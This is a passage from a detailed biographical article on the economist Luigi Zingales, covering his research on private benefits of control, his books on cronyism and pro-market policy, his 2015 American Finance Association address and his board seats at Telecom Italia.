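# Luigi Zingales: career, research, books and board roles

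## From Padua to Chicago: his training and his research on corporate control

Luigi Zingales (born in Padua on 8 February 1963) is an Italian economist who has taught finance at the University of Chicago's business school since 1992. He became known for measuring the value of controlling a company and how much of that value the other shareholders don't receive. He has since written two books on markets for general readers, been president of the American Finance Association and sat on the boards of Telecom Italia and Eni. He also directs the Stigler Center, a Chicago research centre that studies how special interests distort capitalism.

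Zingales earned his first degree, in economics, from Bocconi University in Milan in 1987. He moved to the United States the next year, earned a PhD in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1992 and joined the Chicago faculty within months. His faculty page, Chicago Booth's *Luigi Zingales*, gives his current title as Robert C. McCormack Distinguished Service Professor of Entrepreneurship and Finance, and lists the 2003 Bernácer Prize for the best young European financial economist. Another university profile, UChicago News' *Luigi Zingales*, wrongly places his doctorate at Berkeley. MIT holds the thesis, Zingales (1992), *The value of corporate control*, and lists James Poterba and Oliver Hart as his advisers.

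### Why he left Italy

Zingales described his path to MIT in *A 21st-Century Italian Immigrant to America*, a 2012 essay in The Globalist adapted from his second book. People around him, including his father, warned him that an academic career in Italy began with unpaid work on a local professor's research and consulting jobs, which Italians call carrying the bag. The most famous professor at his college declined to supervise his undergraduate thesis, saying he had no time, but made time for a classmate with an influential backer. The professor later refused to write Zingales a letter of recommendation, saying he wrote only for students he had supervised. Zingales studied extra hard for the admissions tests and got into MIT without the letter.

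Zingales still thought of returning to Italy. While Chicago was hiring him, he applied in a national competition for an Italian associate professorship, and an Italian professor asked him to withdraw. He learned that if he didn't, the judges would write a terrible report that would stay on his record for ever. He suspected that he had a better record than the local candidate who had waited his turn. Chicago gave him tenure after six years, less than half the time he thought it would have taken in Italy.

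This is one man's account, written for a book that argues a case, and it does not include the professors' responses. The CV that the oil company Eni published when he was a candidate for its board shows that other Italian institutions did help him, even if the universities did not. The magazine *Il Mondo* gave his undergraduate thesis a prize in 1988, and he held fellowships from an Italian insurer and an Italian bank for three of his four years of graduate study.

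In an interview for EconoFact's *Costs of Corruption* (2025), Zingales recalled his first hurricane warning in Boston, when the mayor told residents to stay indoors and tape their windows. His reaction "as an Italian" was that the mayor's brother must be selling tape, and he was astonished to see everybody do as the mayor said. The conduct he suspected, in which someone in charge of other people's money steers purchases towards his own family, is a small-scale version of the problem he went on to study in companies.

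### Shares, votes and the people in control

A company divides its ownership into shares. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on part of the profits. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and supervises the managers and approves the big decisions. Whoever has enough votes to choose the board is the controlling shareholder. More than half of the votes is always enough, but 30 percent may do when thousands of small investors hold the rest and few of them vote. The other owners are called minority shareholders, even when together they own 70 percent of the company.

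In *Private Benefits of Control* (2002), Alexander Dyck, then at Harvard Business School, and Zingales start from the view that shares of the same kind do not all pay their owners the same, contrary to what textbook finance long assumed. Private benefits of control are gains from controlling a company that the other shareholders do not share. Some are psychological, such as the pleasure of command or the pride of running the family firm, though the two economists doubted that pleasure alone could explain premiums of many millions of dollars. Company jets and other perks are the most visible gains but, in their view, not the most important. Outright theft also occurs, but it is rare.

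The most important gains from control lie in a grey area. Suppose a man owns 30 percent of a listed manufacturer, enough to control it, and all of a small firm that supplies it with parts. He has the manufacturer pay 100 too much for the parts. He bears 30 of the loss through his stake in the manufacturer but gains the full 100 through the supplier, so he comes out 70 ahead at the expense of the minority shareholders. The overcharge is hard to prove because honest experts disagree about the fair price of a part, and even a small one adds up over a large volume of trade. Similarly, a controlling shareholder who hears of a promising venture through the company can pursue it through another firm that he owns.

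This is also why private benefits are so hard to measure. If outsiders could document them, minority shareholders would sue for their share, and the benefits would no longer be private.

Private benefits are not always wasteful. An executive may be the only person able to exploit an opportunity that the company itself does not want. Private benefits also make useful takeovers possible in a 1980 model by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who later advised Zingales's thesis. In the model, small shareholders will not sell unless the price includes the full value of the improvements a buyer plans, so the buyer needs some gain that he does not have to share with them. For this reason, Dyck and Zingales set out to measure the size of private benefits and declined to judge whether they are good or bad for society as a whole.

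### The price of a vote in Milan

Zingales made his first attempt with share prices in Milan. Since 1974 Italian law had allowed listed companies to issue shares without votes, and many large ones did. According to Caprio and Croci's *The Determinants of the Voting Premium in Italy*, holders of non-voting shares received a minimum dividend of 5 percent of face value, and somewhat more than the voting shares whenever those paid a dividend. Non-voting shares could make up no more than half of a company's capital. An investor could therefore buy two claims on the same business, one with a better dividend and the other with a vote. The voting premium is the gap between their prices, divided by the price of the non-voting share.

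*The Value of the Voting Right* (Zingales, 1994) found that voting shares on the Milan Stock Exchange traded at an 82 percent premium over non-voting shares, in data from 1987 to 1990. If a company's non-voting share cost 100, its voting share cost about 182, even though the voting share paid a smaller dividend.

This number doesn't measure private benefits directly, because the small investors who trade on an ordinary day will never run the company. Their votes are valuable only because rivals may fight for control and need them. So the premium reflects both the chance of such a fight and the price a vote would fetch in it, which depends on what the winner hopes to extract. The premium also depends on how the votes are divided. If one family holds 51 percent, nobody needs the other shareholders' votes. If three shareholders hold 40, 30 and 30 percent, any two of them make a majority, so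 the holder of 30 is as powerful as the holder of 40. Economists often measure this power with the Shapley value, which is based on how often a given holder's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

The Milan premium varied with the ownership structure and the concentration of votes, which is consistent with this reasoning. Zingales argued that the premium's size made sense if private benefits in Italy were enormous. A case study in the same article suggested that these benefits could easily exceed 60 percent of the value of a company's non-voting equity.

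The setting makes this believable. Aganin and Volpin, who traced the control of companies on the Milan exchange through the twentieth century, describe weak legal protection for investors, poor enforcement and pyramid-shaped corporate groups. In a pyramid, a family that owns 51 percent of one company, which owns 51 percent of a second, controls the second with a claim to only 26 percent of its profits. The smaller the family's share of the profits, the less it loses when money is diverted from the company.

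But the 82 percent figure reflects the period that Zingales studied. Caprio and Croci followed the premium from the 1970s to 2003 and found that it was below 30 percent in 1985, jumped to about 80 percent in the years he studied, slipped to about 60 percent in the 1990s and ended near 20 percent. The late fall fits with a 1998 law that strengthened the position of minority shareholders. Other evidence fits less well, because from 1992 a buyer of control had to make an offer for all the voting shares but not the non-voting ones, which should have made votes more valuable, and takeovers peaked in the late 1990s while the premium fell. In most of those takeovers, controlling shareholders bought companies in their own groups without a contest. Since the premium responds to other things besides private benefits, the late-1980s figure is not a permanent measure of Italian capitalism.

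### The price of a controlling block

Many countries do not allow non-voting shares, so the Milan method cannot be used for a worldwide comparison. The second method requires only the sale of a controlling stake. The buyer pays for control as well as a claim on profits, while investors on the exchange pay only for the claim on profits. The extra price per share is the control premium. Michael Barclay and Clifford Holderness introduced this measure in 1989.

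If a company's 100 shares trade at 10 each, the market values its equity at 1,000. A buyer who pays 15 each for a controlling block of 30 shares pays a control premium of 5 a share, or 50 percent. The block costs 450, compared with 300 at the market price, and the extra 150 is the estimate of the private benefits. That is 15 percent of the company's equity (0.5 × 0.3).

Dyck and Zingales applied this to 39 countries in a 2004 *Journal of Finance* article, reprinted in Claessens and Laeven's *A Reader in International Corporate Finance* (2006). In their example, the Ofer brothers bought 53 percent of Israel Corporation from the Eisenberg family in January 1999 at 508 shekels a share. Two days after the announcement, the shares traded at 363 shekels. The brothers had therefore paid a 40 percent premium, which, multiplied by their 53 percent stake, gives private benefits of 21 percent of equity.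 Dyck and Zingales used the later price because by then investors had taken account of how the new owner was likely to run the business.

Dyck and Zingales chose the sales from a commercial database of mergers. They took deals between 1990 and 2000 in which a buyer's stake in a listed company rose from below 20 percent to above it, and they read the news stories on each one to check that control had changed hands. They excluded every deal in which the law tied the price of the block to the price on the exchange. In Britain, for instance, anyone who bought 30 percent had to offer the same terms to all shareholders, so only smaller blocks qualified. More than a quarter of the remaining British blocks were between 29 and 30 percent.

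That left 393 sales. Control was worth 14 percent of equity on average when countries are weighted equally, and 10 percent when sales are. Country averages ranged from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil.

| Country | Sales | Mean (% of equity) | Median (% of equity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 11 | 65 | 49 |
| Czech Republic | 6 | 58 | 35 |
| Italy | 8 | 37 | 16 |
| Israel | 9 | 27 | 21 |
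| Germany | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| France | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 46 | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 21 | −4 | −1 |

Italy has the fifth-highest mean of the 39 countries, which seems to support what Zingales had found in Milan. But that mean rests on only eight sales, including one with an estimate of 164 percent of the company's equity. Without that sale, the Italian mean drops to about 19 percent. By the median, Italy ranks tenth. After the two economists adjusted for the type of deal, the industry and the parties involved, the Italian estimate was still 31 percent, but the margin of error had grown too wide to rule out zero by the usual standards. The difference between the groups of countries at the top and the bottom is much more certain than any single country's rank.

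### What the sale price leaves out

A buyer who bargains well pays less than control is worth to him, and the difference never appears in the price. Dyck and Zingales worked out how much this matters. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the private benefits of the seller and the buyer, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ the value of the company to ordinary shareholders under each of them, and *α* the fraction of the company in the block. Let *λ*, between 0 and 1, stand for the seller's bargaining power. The price of the block is then

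*P* = *λ*(*B*₂ + *αY*₂) + (1 − *λ*)(*B*₁ + *αY*₁).

The method subtracts what the block would cost on the exchange, *αY*₂, which leaves an estimate of

*λB*₂ + (1 − *λ*)*B*₁ − *α*(1 − *λ*)(*Y*₂ − *Y*₁).

If the seller has all the bargaining power (*λ* = 1), the estimate equals the buyer's private benefits. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of the buyer's and seller's private benefits, minus a correction for any improvement the buyer brings but does not pay for.

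Suppose private benefits are worth 150 to the buyer and the same to the seller, the block is 30 percent of the shares, and the company is worth 1,000 under the old owner and 1,100 under the new one. A buyer with all the bargaining power pays the lowest price the seller would accept, which is 150 plus 30 percent of 1,000, or 450. The same shares now trade for 330 on the exchange, so the method puts private benefits at 120, which is 30 too low.

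The error looks small in the real data. The authors estimate that sellers captured about two-thirds of the gains on average, and even if they had captured none, the average understatement would have been 2.2 percentage points of equity. Correcting for it raised the American figure from 1.0 to 2.7 percent and left the ranking of countries largely unchanged.

Zingales's two methods also do not capture the personal rewards of control, and this omission is harder to correct. A founder's daughter may treasure running the firm, but no outsider will pay for her pride, so it is not reflected in the price. Such families also sell less often, which keeps their companies out of the sample. Both methods therefore understate the value of control most where its rewards are personal. This could well include Italy, where families controlled almost two-thirds of the companies in Caprio and Croci's data. Sales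 of control are also rare and may cluster in unusual circumstances. Many of the Japanese deals were rescues, in which a company in financial trouble issued new shares to a new owner, and this may help explain why control there seems to have a negative value.

Dyck and Zingales's estimates from block sales can be checked against those of the economist Tatiana Nenova, who had applied the voting-share approach to 18 countries. The results were mostly similar but differed widely for Australia and Brazil. Nenova put the value of control at 23 percent of equity in both countries, while the block sales gave 2 percent for Australia and 65 percent for Brazil. Dyck and Zingales attributed the difference to the kinds of companies that issue two classes of shares.

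### What large private benefits go with

Theory predicts that where control brings large private benefits, founders will be reluctant to list their companies on an exchange, and will keep a controlling block if they do. The data fit this prediction. In the 2002 version of the study, which used 412 sales, an increase of one standard deviation in private benefits was associated with a 48 percent fall in the stock-market wealth held by outside shareholders, relative to national income. Governments in countries with large private benefits also sold more state companies by private negotiation and fewer through the exchange.

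Private benefits were lower where minority shareholders had more legal rights and the law was firmly enforced, as other economists had expected. More surprisingly, they were also lower where competition, newspaper circulation and tax compliance were higher. Newspaper circulation and tax compliance had the strongest effects when the explanations were tested against one another. The argument about taxes is that a government that taxes profits is in effect a minority shareholder in every company, with the same interest in finding out what the company really earned. Unlike a shareholder with a small stake, it also has a reason to prosecute when the case costs more than it recovers, because doing so deters other companies.

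In Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control*, a summary for general readers, Zingales concluded from this that "the fastest road to financial development is improving a country's corporate taxation system." The evidence does not support so strong a claim. Countries with honest tax offices also tend to have good courts and widely read newspapers, and a sample of 39 countries is too small to separate the effects of each, as the study acknowledges. The study does establish that company law need not be the only remedy, which most of the field had assumed it was. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, repeated the analysis for 1999 to 2007. They confirmed the link with investor protection and found that private benefits had fallen significantly over time.

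### Does finance make countries grow?

If private benefits stunt stock markets, they may also do harm beyond those markets. Zingales had already studied that possibility with Raghuram Rajan, a Chicago colleague. Rich countries have large banks and busy stock exchanges, but that alone doesn't show that finance causes growth, since growth may create the demand for finance.

In *Financial Dependence and Growth* (1996), published in the *American Economic Review* in 1998, Rajan and Zingales got around the difficulty by comparing industries within countries. A drug company must pay for years of research before it sells anything, so it needs outside money, while a firm in an old and steady trade can fund itself from its sales. If finance helps growth, good financial markets should help the first kind of industry more than the second. Rajan and Zingales used American companies to estimate how much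 outside money each industry needs, then looked at how the same industries had grown in other countries. Their comparison removes the effects of anything that helps or hurts a whole country, such as a wise government or an oil find, and of anything that helps an industry everywhere.

As predicted, industries that relied more on outside money grew disproportionately faster in countries with more developed financial markets, in a large sample of countries over the 1980s. Reverse causation does not easily explain this pattern, because general prosperity would not obviously favor those industries in particular.

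A later note, *Financial Dependence and Growth Revisited*, suggests instead that the industries that raised a lot of outside money in America may have been the ones with the best prospects worldwide at the time. The test would then show that good financial markets help firms to seize new opportunities, whatever their technology requires. The two readings differ mainly on how finance helps, not on whether it matters, and on both, bad financial markets do the most harm to firms that have plans but no money of their own. Rajan and Zingales made the case for such firms to a wider public in *Saving Capitalism from the Capitalists* (2003).

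## The books and the presidential address: favouring markets is not favouring business

Zingales argues that many countries have kept their financial markets small, even though open ones do so much for new firms, because the people who run established firms often prefer it that way. He calls a policy pro-market when it keeps competition open and pro-business when it helps existing firms. Most people treat these as the same thing, he told the Carolina Journal, and the two often do go together. Courts that enforce contracts quickly, for example, help an old manufacturer as well as a start-up, whereas a tariff helps only the manufacturer, by keeping out foreign rivals at the expense of everyone who buys the goods.

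### A bank rescue as a test case

A bank rescue is harder to classify as pro-market or pro-business than a tariff, because when a large bank fails, healthy firms may lose their credit and other banks may lose what they lent to it. A government that steps in can therefore fairly claim to be protecting the market.

Suppose a bank owes 100 and its loans are worth only 90. If the government puts in 15, the creditors get all their money back, the shareholders keep their shares and the executives keep their jobs. Taxpayers bear a loss that the shareholders and creditors had been paid to risk. The government could instead put the bank through a special bankruptcy, in which the shares would become worthless, the creditors would lose 10, and the bank would go on lending under new owners. Zingales argued for this during the financial crisis, but the banks did not want it and it did not happen. Marketplace's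 *The shift from pro-market to pro-business* (2012) reports that he wanted a "managed bankruptcy" that would make investors, creditors and executives bear most of the cost.

By his test the first rescue is pro-business and the second is pro-market, although the government intervenes heavily in both. David Henderson, who reviewed Zingales's second book for the Hoover Institution, noted that Zingales objected to how the government acted in 2008, but not necessarily to the fact that it acted. Zingales compared its approach to giving an addict in withdrawal a year's supply of drugs.

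The managed bankruptcy depends on having a law under which a bank can fail cheaply. Zingales himself described how the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed without one. Lehman held derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price, such as an interest rate) with a face value of $35 trillion. Under a 2005 law, it had to pay for replacing each contract with an identical one from another firm. At a typical cost of 0.15 percent, that came to $52.5 billion, and Lehman's bondholders got back less than nine cents on the dollar. A government with only that law available might reasonably decide that a rescue would do less damage. The distinction between favouring markets and favouring business is therefore more useful for writing bankruptcy law in advance than for deciding what to do when a bank is failing.

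### Why established firms oppose open finance

Rajan and Zingales set out the theory behind the distinction in *Saving Capitalism from the Capitalists* (2003), starting with two ways of lending. Lenders who can rely on published accounts and honest courts can lend to strangers, which gives newcomers with good plans but no connections a chance to compete. Without such accounts and courts, lenders will lend only to firms they have some hold over, such as by being their only source of credit.

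Established firms therefore have a reason to oppose open finance. They can pay for new factories out of their profits or borrow from bankers who have known them for years, so it brings them little money and many rivals. They can also block it discreetly. Gary Galles, an economist at Pepperdine University, explained how in FEE's *Saving Capitalism from the Capitalists* (2019), a reprint of his 2004 review. A tariff is visible and its supporters have to defend it, but few voters notice when a government fails to build the institutions needed for lending to strangers.

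Established firms are few, however, and need allies to change the law. They find them in a slump, when people who have lost jobs or savings want protection from the market. The firms use public anger to get laws that restrict competition, and these laws can last for decades after the slump ends.

The theory also predicts when established firms will change sides. Lindsey summarised the conditions in a favourable review, *Saving Capitalism from the Capitalists*: new technology opens up markets, or foreign competitors enter the old ones, and the firms' usual sources of money are no longer enough.

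Rajan and Zingales gave the historical evidence in a companion article, "The Great Reversals" (2003). By most of their measures, countries had more developed financial systems in 1913 than in 1980, and passed their 1913 level only towards the end of the century. In 1913 the shares on the French stock market were worth 78 percent of the country's annual output, compared with 39 percent in the United States. By 1980 the French figure had dropped to 9 percent and the American one had risen to 46 percent. This is hard to reconcile with theories that trace financial development to a country's legal tradition or culture, because France had much the same legal tradition throughout.

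The two economists attributed the fall and recovery to the closing and reopening of borders. They argued that established firms stop resisting only when both trade and capital can move freely. If only trade is free, firms under pressure from imports may ask the government for cheap loans. If only capital is free, the largest firms can borrow abroad and do not need a better market at home. Their examples include the Japanese Bond Committee, through which banks controlled which companies could issue bonds. The banks lost this control once companies could raise money abroad.

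The timing fits, but two world wars, a depression and bouts of high inflation between 1913 and 1980 would have shrunk many stock markets even if no firm had lobbied. In *Schumpeter Redux* (2006), the financial historian Richard Sylla also thought that the authors might have overstated the significance of the reversal and that their evidence was sometimes flawed, though he found their warning about established firms well worth pondering.

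Galles objected mainly to the book's remedies. Rajan and Zingales wanted free trade, a better safety net for people who lose from competition, heavier inheritance taxes, and property taxes in place of income taxes. Galles asked how a country could pass such taxes if established firms, which own most of the property, also dominate its politics. He also thought the taxes would weaken property rights. The first criticism is more damaging because it uses the book's own premises. Somebody with power has to want open markets, but the theory suggests that those with power will not. Zingales's next book was partly an attempt to find people with power who would support open markets.

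### An Italian's warning to America

The second book, *A Capitalism for the People* (2012), grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2022 interview, *We desperately need more of the ordoliberal tradition*, Zingales recalled that the crisis had shocked him less than the reaction of other economists, who were far more forgiving of it than they would have been of mass unemployment. He published a first response, *Capitalism After the Crisis* (2009), in *National Affairs* and later expanded it into the book.

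Zingales feared that the United States was becoming like Italy, the country he had left. In a passage of the 2009 essay that Future of Capitalism (2009) quoted, he argued that the more a government spends, the easier it becomes to make money from its favours and contracts, which is less risky than starting a business. In the book, he wrote that favouritism had gone so far in Italy that hospitals chose even emergency-room doctors mainly for their political ties.

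One of Zingales's American examples was Robert Rubin, who by his account lobbied as Treasury secretary for a change in the law to legalise the merger of Citigroup and the insurer Travelers retroactively. Rubin resigned the day after the House of Representatives passed it, and three months later Citigroup hired him on a salary of $15 million. William Voegeli, in a review excerpted by the John Locke Foundation, highlighted another example, the food company Archer Daniels Midland, which made political contributions and earned profits on ethanol and sugar that depended on subsidies and tariffs. For Zingales, the worst sign was a start-up that worked out its lobbying strategy before its market strategy.

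These stories illustrate the danger but don't measure it. In the 2022 interview, Zingales said that Ronald Reagan attended no fundraising events in his second campaign and Barack Obama attended 271. That comparison doesn't measure the danger either, because it counts what candidates did for money and leaves out what donors got for it. His estimates with Dyck had put the value of controlling a company far higher in Italy than in America. They concern owners rather than politicians, and the Italian one is shaky, but they suggest that America had much room to get worse.

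He expected the fall to be self-reinforcing. Voters who think the rich got their money through connections stop caring whether the law protects property. Firms then look for political protection, which costs money and goes to those with the best connections, and this makes voters even angrier. Zingales saw the start of this in March 2009, when the House voted 328 to 93 for a 90 percent tax on bonuses that rescued banks had already awarded.

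Zingales also saw the same anger as his best hope. In the 2003 book, angry people had been the allies of established firms, and he now wanted to turn their anger against those firms. His essay described two paths for America. The first, in the ending that Joshua Wright quoted approvingly in *Zingales on Capitalism After the Crisis* (2009), was to turn "popular rage" into support for pro-market reforms, even ones that large financial firms would dislike. The second, in the passage that the law professor Ilya Somin quoted, led to more resentment and cronyism, and Zingales thought the Obama administration had chosen it.

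### What he proposed, and the objections

His most inventive proposal was to ban subsidies and let any citizen enforce the ban. A subsidy of $100 million costs each American about 30 cents, so nobody fights it, while the firm that receives it will fight hard to keep it. Zingales would let any citizen sue the subsidised industry on the state's behalf, recover the money and keep 15 or 20 percent. A citizen who successfully challenged a $100 million subsidy would therefore gain at least $15 million.

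He also wanted to tax corporate lobbying, and to have competition authorities consider how much political power a merger would create. Later he called for America to separate commercial banks, which take deposits, from investment banks, which trade and issue securities, as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 had done. He valued the separation because it split a powerful lobby in two. He accepted that its repeal in 1999 had not caused the crisis, since the big institutions that failed had been purely one kind of bank or the other.

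Reviewers liked the diagnosis better than the cures. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, the *Financial Times* called his "fundamental diagnosis" right, while Publishers Weekly, reviewing *A Capitalism for the People*, found the argument "engaging if imprecise." Henderson complained that Zingales explained brilliantly why financial regulators do harm, then proposed rules that only trustworthy regulators could apply. A review in *The Review of Austrian Economics*, *Luigi Zingales, A Capitalism For the People*, made a similar criticism. Zingales would tolerate no subsidies but was relaxed about regulation, although a favour is probably easier to hide in an obscure regulation than in the budget.

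Zingales acknowledged in the book that if industry can capture the state, using the state against industry might be a cure "worse than the disease." He gave a fuller answer in his 2015 address to the American Finance Association, arguing that rules should be simple, that Congress should pass them itself, and that they should change people's incentives beforehand instead of punishing them afterwards. He wanted private lawsuits to enforce the rules where possible, because a company can win over an agency more easily than it can a whole class of plaintiffs. This is a good defence of the subsidy ban but not of the merger proposal, because an official would have to judge when a company has too much political power, and the company would lobby that official.

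Henderson also criticised Zingales for compromising on deposit insurance. Zingales had conceded that ending it would restrain reckless banks better than separating them, but doubted that the banks were ready. Henderson asked why an opponent of cronyism should give way to the bank lobby, and pointed to a milder option in which depositors would bear 10 percent of any loss above $10,000. Somebody with $11,000 in a failed bank would get back $10,900, and so would have some reason to care how the bank behaved. Zingales came close to conceding the point in 2015, when he told economists to stop trimming their proposals to what lobbies would accept.

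Henderson's historical objection is weaker. Zingales had written that Congress passed the first antitrust law to increase competition. Henderson cited research by Thomas DiLorenzo, who found that in the 1880s output grew by 175 percent in the supposedly monopolised industries, against 24 percent in the whole economy, and that prices fell in six of the seven industries whose prices he examined. New technology could have these effects even in an industry with a monopoly. But DiLorenzo also found that small firms had lobbied for the law to hold back more efficient rivals, as Zingales's own theory would lead one to expect.

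Asked in 2022 about the popular pro-market movement he had wanted, Zingales said he had "lost that hope." He said Donald Trump had immediately reminded him of Silvio Berlusconi, the businessman who became Italy's prime minister. He had not written a third book, he explained, because he had no solution to offer.

### "Does Finance Benefit Society?"

Zingales was president of the American Finance Association, the main society of academic finance economists, in 2014. In the address that closes the president's term, delivered in January 2015, he attacked his colleagues' complacency. *Presidential Address* (Zingales, 2015) opens with surveys. Among American adults, 48 percent thought the financial system hurt the economy and 34 percent thought it helped. Even among readers of *The Economist*, 57 percent rejected the claim that financial innovation boosts growth.

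Zingales thought finance professors should worry about this even if it was ignorance, because of the circle he had described in his book. Lending to strangers depends on courts, and courts depend on public support. If the public turns against finance, only financiers rich enough to buy political protection will survive. He argued that competitive markets benefit everybody a little, but nobody enough to pay lobbyists to defend them.

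He also thought the public was partly right. American finance had grown from 4 percent of national output in 1960 to 8 percent in 2012, and economists had no good evidence that all of this growth was useful. This qualified his own work with Rajan. Countries with more finance grow faster on average, but a country that already has a great deal may not gain from more. Zingales cited a study by Jean-Louis Arcand, Enrico Berkes and Ugo Panizza, who found that once private credit reaches about 80 to 100 percent of national output, further lending goes with slower economic growth.

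Zingales knew of no evidence that junk bonds, options and many other markets helped growth. He treated this lack of evidence as a finding, reasoning that researchers before 2008 had every reason to look for benefits, so they must have looked and found none. That goes too far because, as he admitted in a footnote, noisy data can hide a real effect.

As evidence of harm, Zingales then listed $138 billion that financial institutions had paid over alleged misconduct between 2012 and 2014, including $113 billion related to mortgages. He called these payments fines from enforcement agencies, but the list also includes settlements with the private insurers MBIA and AIG. He added an estimate, from his work with Dyck and Adair Morse, that fraud cost $380 billion a year at large American companies. That figure covers companies in all industries, so it cannot show that finance is worse than the others.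 He also cited more direct evidence of how firms mislead customers. Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée had examined 55,000 investment products sold to the European public and found that the more complex ones carried higher markups and went to less sophisticated buyers.

Zingales's most useful example was the payday loan, a small loan that falls due in full within two to four weeks. The fee of $15 to $20 per $100 comes to more than 400 percent a year. Most borrowers cannot repay the full amount at once, so they borrow again and pay another fee. Competition does not bring the price down, because customers don't foresee the repeated fees. High fees attract more shops, each with too few customers to make an unusual profit. In 2010 Colorado required lenders to offer repayment in instalments. Three years later borrowers were paying 44 percent less in interest than in 2009, half the shops had closed,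 and each remaining shop served 80 percent more customers.

These figures compare Colorado only with its own past, so the recovery from the recession may explain part of the change. Still, the case shows how a regulation can be pro-market but bad for many of the businesses in that market. It also raises Galles's question again. Lenders would oppose such a rule, their customers would not see the need for it, and people ruined by the loans would want a ban. Zingales asked who would lobby for it but named nobody.

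### What he asked of finance professors

In 2015 he argued that academics should do part of the work by exposing misconduct, as they had when they showed that companies were backdating executives' stock options to make them more valuable. They can do this only when they can get the data. As a young professor, Zingales was using confidential records at the Bank of Italy, which supervised the country's banks, and asked to test whether industrialists who sat on a bank's board got cheap loans from it. Such loans would have been direct evidence of a private benefit of control. The Bank of Italy stonewalled him, and he came to believe that its officials suspected the loans existed and feared a scandal.

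He also proposed reforms, including making sellers liable when they sell complicated products to people who don't understand them. Simple products, such as fixed-rate mortgages and broad index funds, would be exempt so that ordinary savers would not lose access to finance.

Economists call people rational if they commit a crime whenever the gain exceeds the expected punishment, and Zingales feared that students took this as advice. He cited an experiment by Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal in which employees of a large bank behaved more dishonestly after the researchers reminded them of their profession, but people from other industries did not. The experiment tested bank employees, not students, so it supports his point about the culture of banking better than his point about teaching. He wanted professors to teach honest dealing in ordinary finance courses because few students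 attended separate ethics courses.

Some of Zingales's colleagues did not think finance had grown too large. Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had argued in 2014 that people need money managers as they need doctors, because they can't do the job themselves, and that the industry grew to meet this demand. Zingales accepted the comparison but used it against their argument. Americans spend 18 percent of national output on health care, against 10 percent in Sweden, but don't live longer. Finance is also twice as large a share of the economy in America as in Sweden, and he saw no sign that this improved Americans' retirement savings. However, part of the American industry serves foreign customers, so its size overstates what Americans pay.

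### Politics in Italy

In 2012 Zingales helped found Fare per Fermare il Declino ("Act to Stop the Decline"), a small free-market party led by the journalist Oscar Giannino. He resigned in February 2013, days before the general election, after learning that Giannino had falsely claimed a master's degree from the business school where Zingales taught. The party won no seats in the election.

In October 2026, at an economics festival in Turin, he proposed a temporary 15 percent tax on inheritances to pay for a 60 percent cut in the social contributions of workers in their twenties. He also proposed taxes on Italians who live abroad and on computing power. The commentator Mario Seminerio agreed that the problems were real but argued in *Zingales e il corralito fiscale planetario* (2026) that such taxes would badly hurt any country that adopted them alone. The inheritance tax fits the spirit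 of the 2003 book, because it would use inherited wealth to make newcomers cheaper to hire. The tax on emigrants is harder to call pro-market, since the freedom to leave is one of the few things that make governments compete.

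## Independent director at Telecom Italia and Eni

Between 2007 and 2015 Zingales sat on the boards of two of Italy's largest companies, first the phone group Telecom Italia and then the oil group Eni. On both he was an independent director, a board member with no management job and no tie to the company or its controlling owner that could bias his judgement. Independent directors are meant to curb the private benefits of control, which he had studied since his doctorate, because directors picked by the controlling owner have little reason to object to those benefits.

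Independent directors should be the ones who object. They see papers that outside shareholders never see, and they vote on big contracts and executives' pay. But if the controlling owner chooses them and can drop them three years later, they may pass every formal test of independence and still hesitate to object.

### How slate voting works

Italian companies deal with this through slate voting. One or more shareholders put forward a list of candidates, called a slate, and each investor votes for one whole slate. At Telecom Italia in 2011, presenting a slate required 1 percent of the voting shares, according to Telecom Italia (2011), and the outgoing board made no proposals of its own. Four-fifths of the seats went to the slate with the most votes and the rest to the other slates, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano. Minority shareholders could therefore elect directors whom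 the controlling owner had not chosen.

Zingales joined Telecom Italia's board on 16 April 2007. The company's *Shareholders' Meeting Convened* (2007) lists him as an independent director from the slate of the fund manager Arca SGR and other asset management companies. That slate won two of the 19 seats, while Olimpia, the holding company that was then the largest shareholder, won 15.

Twelve days later, a group of investors signed an agreement on how to run Olimpia and a new vehicle called Telco, which took control of Telecom that year. The agreement covered how they would choose candidates for a common slate, according to a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Telco's owners included the Spanish phone company Telefónica, which competed with Telecom in Brazil.

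Telco won 12 of the 15 seats at the next election, in April 2008. Findim, the holding company of the investor Marco Fossati, won two. Zingales took the remaining seat as the only director from the Arca slate, according to Telecom Italia's *press release 14 April* (2008). The new board classed five of its members as independent, three of them from the two minority slates. It put Zingales on its three-member committee for appointments and pay, as Telecom Italia (2008) announced the next day.

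### The vote of April 2011

His third election, on 12 April 2011, shows the rule's effect most clearly. Holders of about 50.1 percent of the shares took part. The votes and seats below come from Blitz Quotidiano. The last column gives the seats each slate would have won if the company had divided all 15 in proportion to votes.

| Slate | Stake in the company (%) | Votes (%) | Seats won | Seats in proportion |
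|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telco | 22.4 | 46.89 | 12 | 7 |
| Investment funds | many small stakes | 39.35 | 3 | 6 |
| Findim | 5.0 | 11.70 | 0 | 2 |

Telco's own shares made up almost 45 percent of the shares represented at the meeting, so it had won little support from other shareholders. The funds' three candidates were Zingales, the manager Ferdinando Beccalli Falco and the academic Francesco Profumo, and all three were elected.

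Findim won no seats, although it was the second-largest shareholder. A common method of allocating seats divides each slate's votes by one, then two, then three, and gives the seats to the highest results. That method produces the same outcome here, because the funds' votes give 39.35, 19.68 and 13.12, all higher than Findim's 11.70.

The rule protects minority shareholders, since the funds might have won no seats under a winner-take-all system. But it also protected Telco, which won a majority of the board with less than half of the votes, while the funds and Findim together had 51 percent of the votes and got a fifth of the seats.

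At the meeting, Findim complained that the accounts did not show shareholders how Telco controlled Telecom. The chairman, Gabriele Galateri, replied that Telco did not control the company, citing the high attendance as proof, and that neither he nor the chief executive, Franco Bernabè, took orders from anybody. The two men may well have acted independently, but the attendance is weak evidence that Telco lacked control, because Telco filled 80 percent of the board that day while owning 22 percent of the company.

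### Looking back or turning the page

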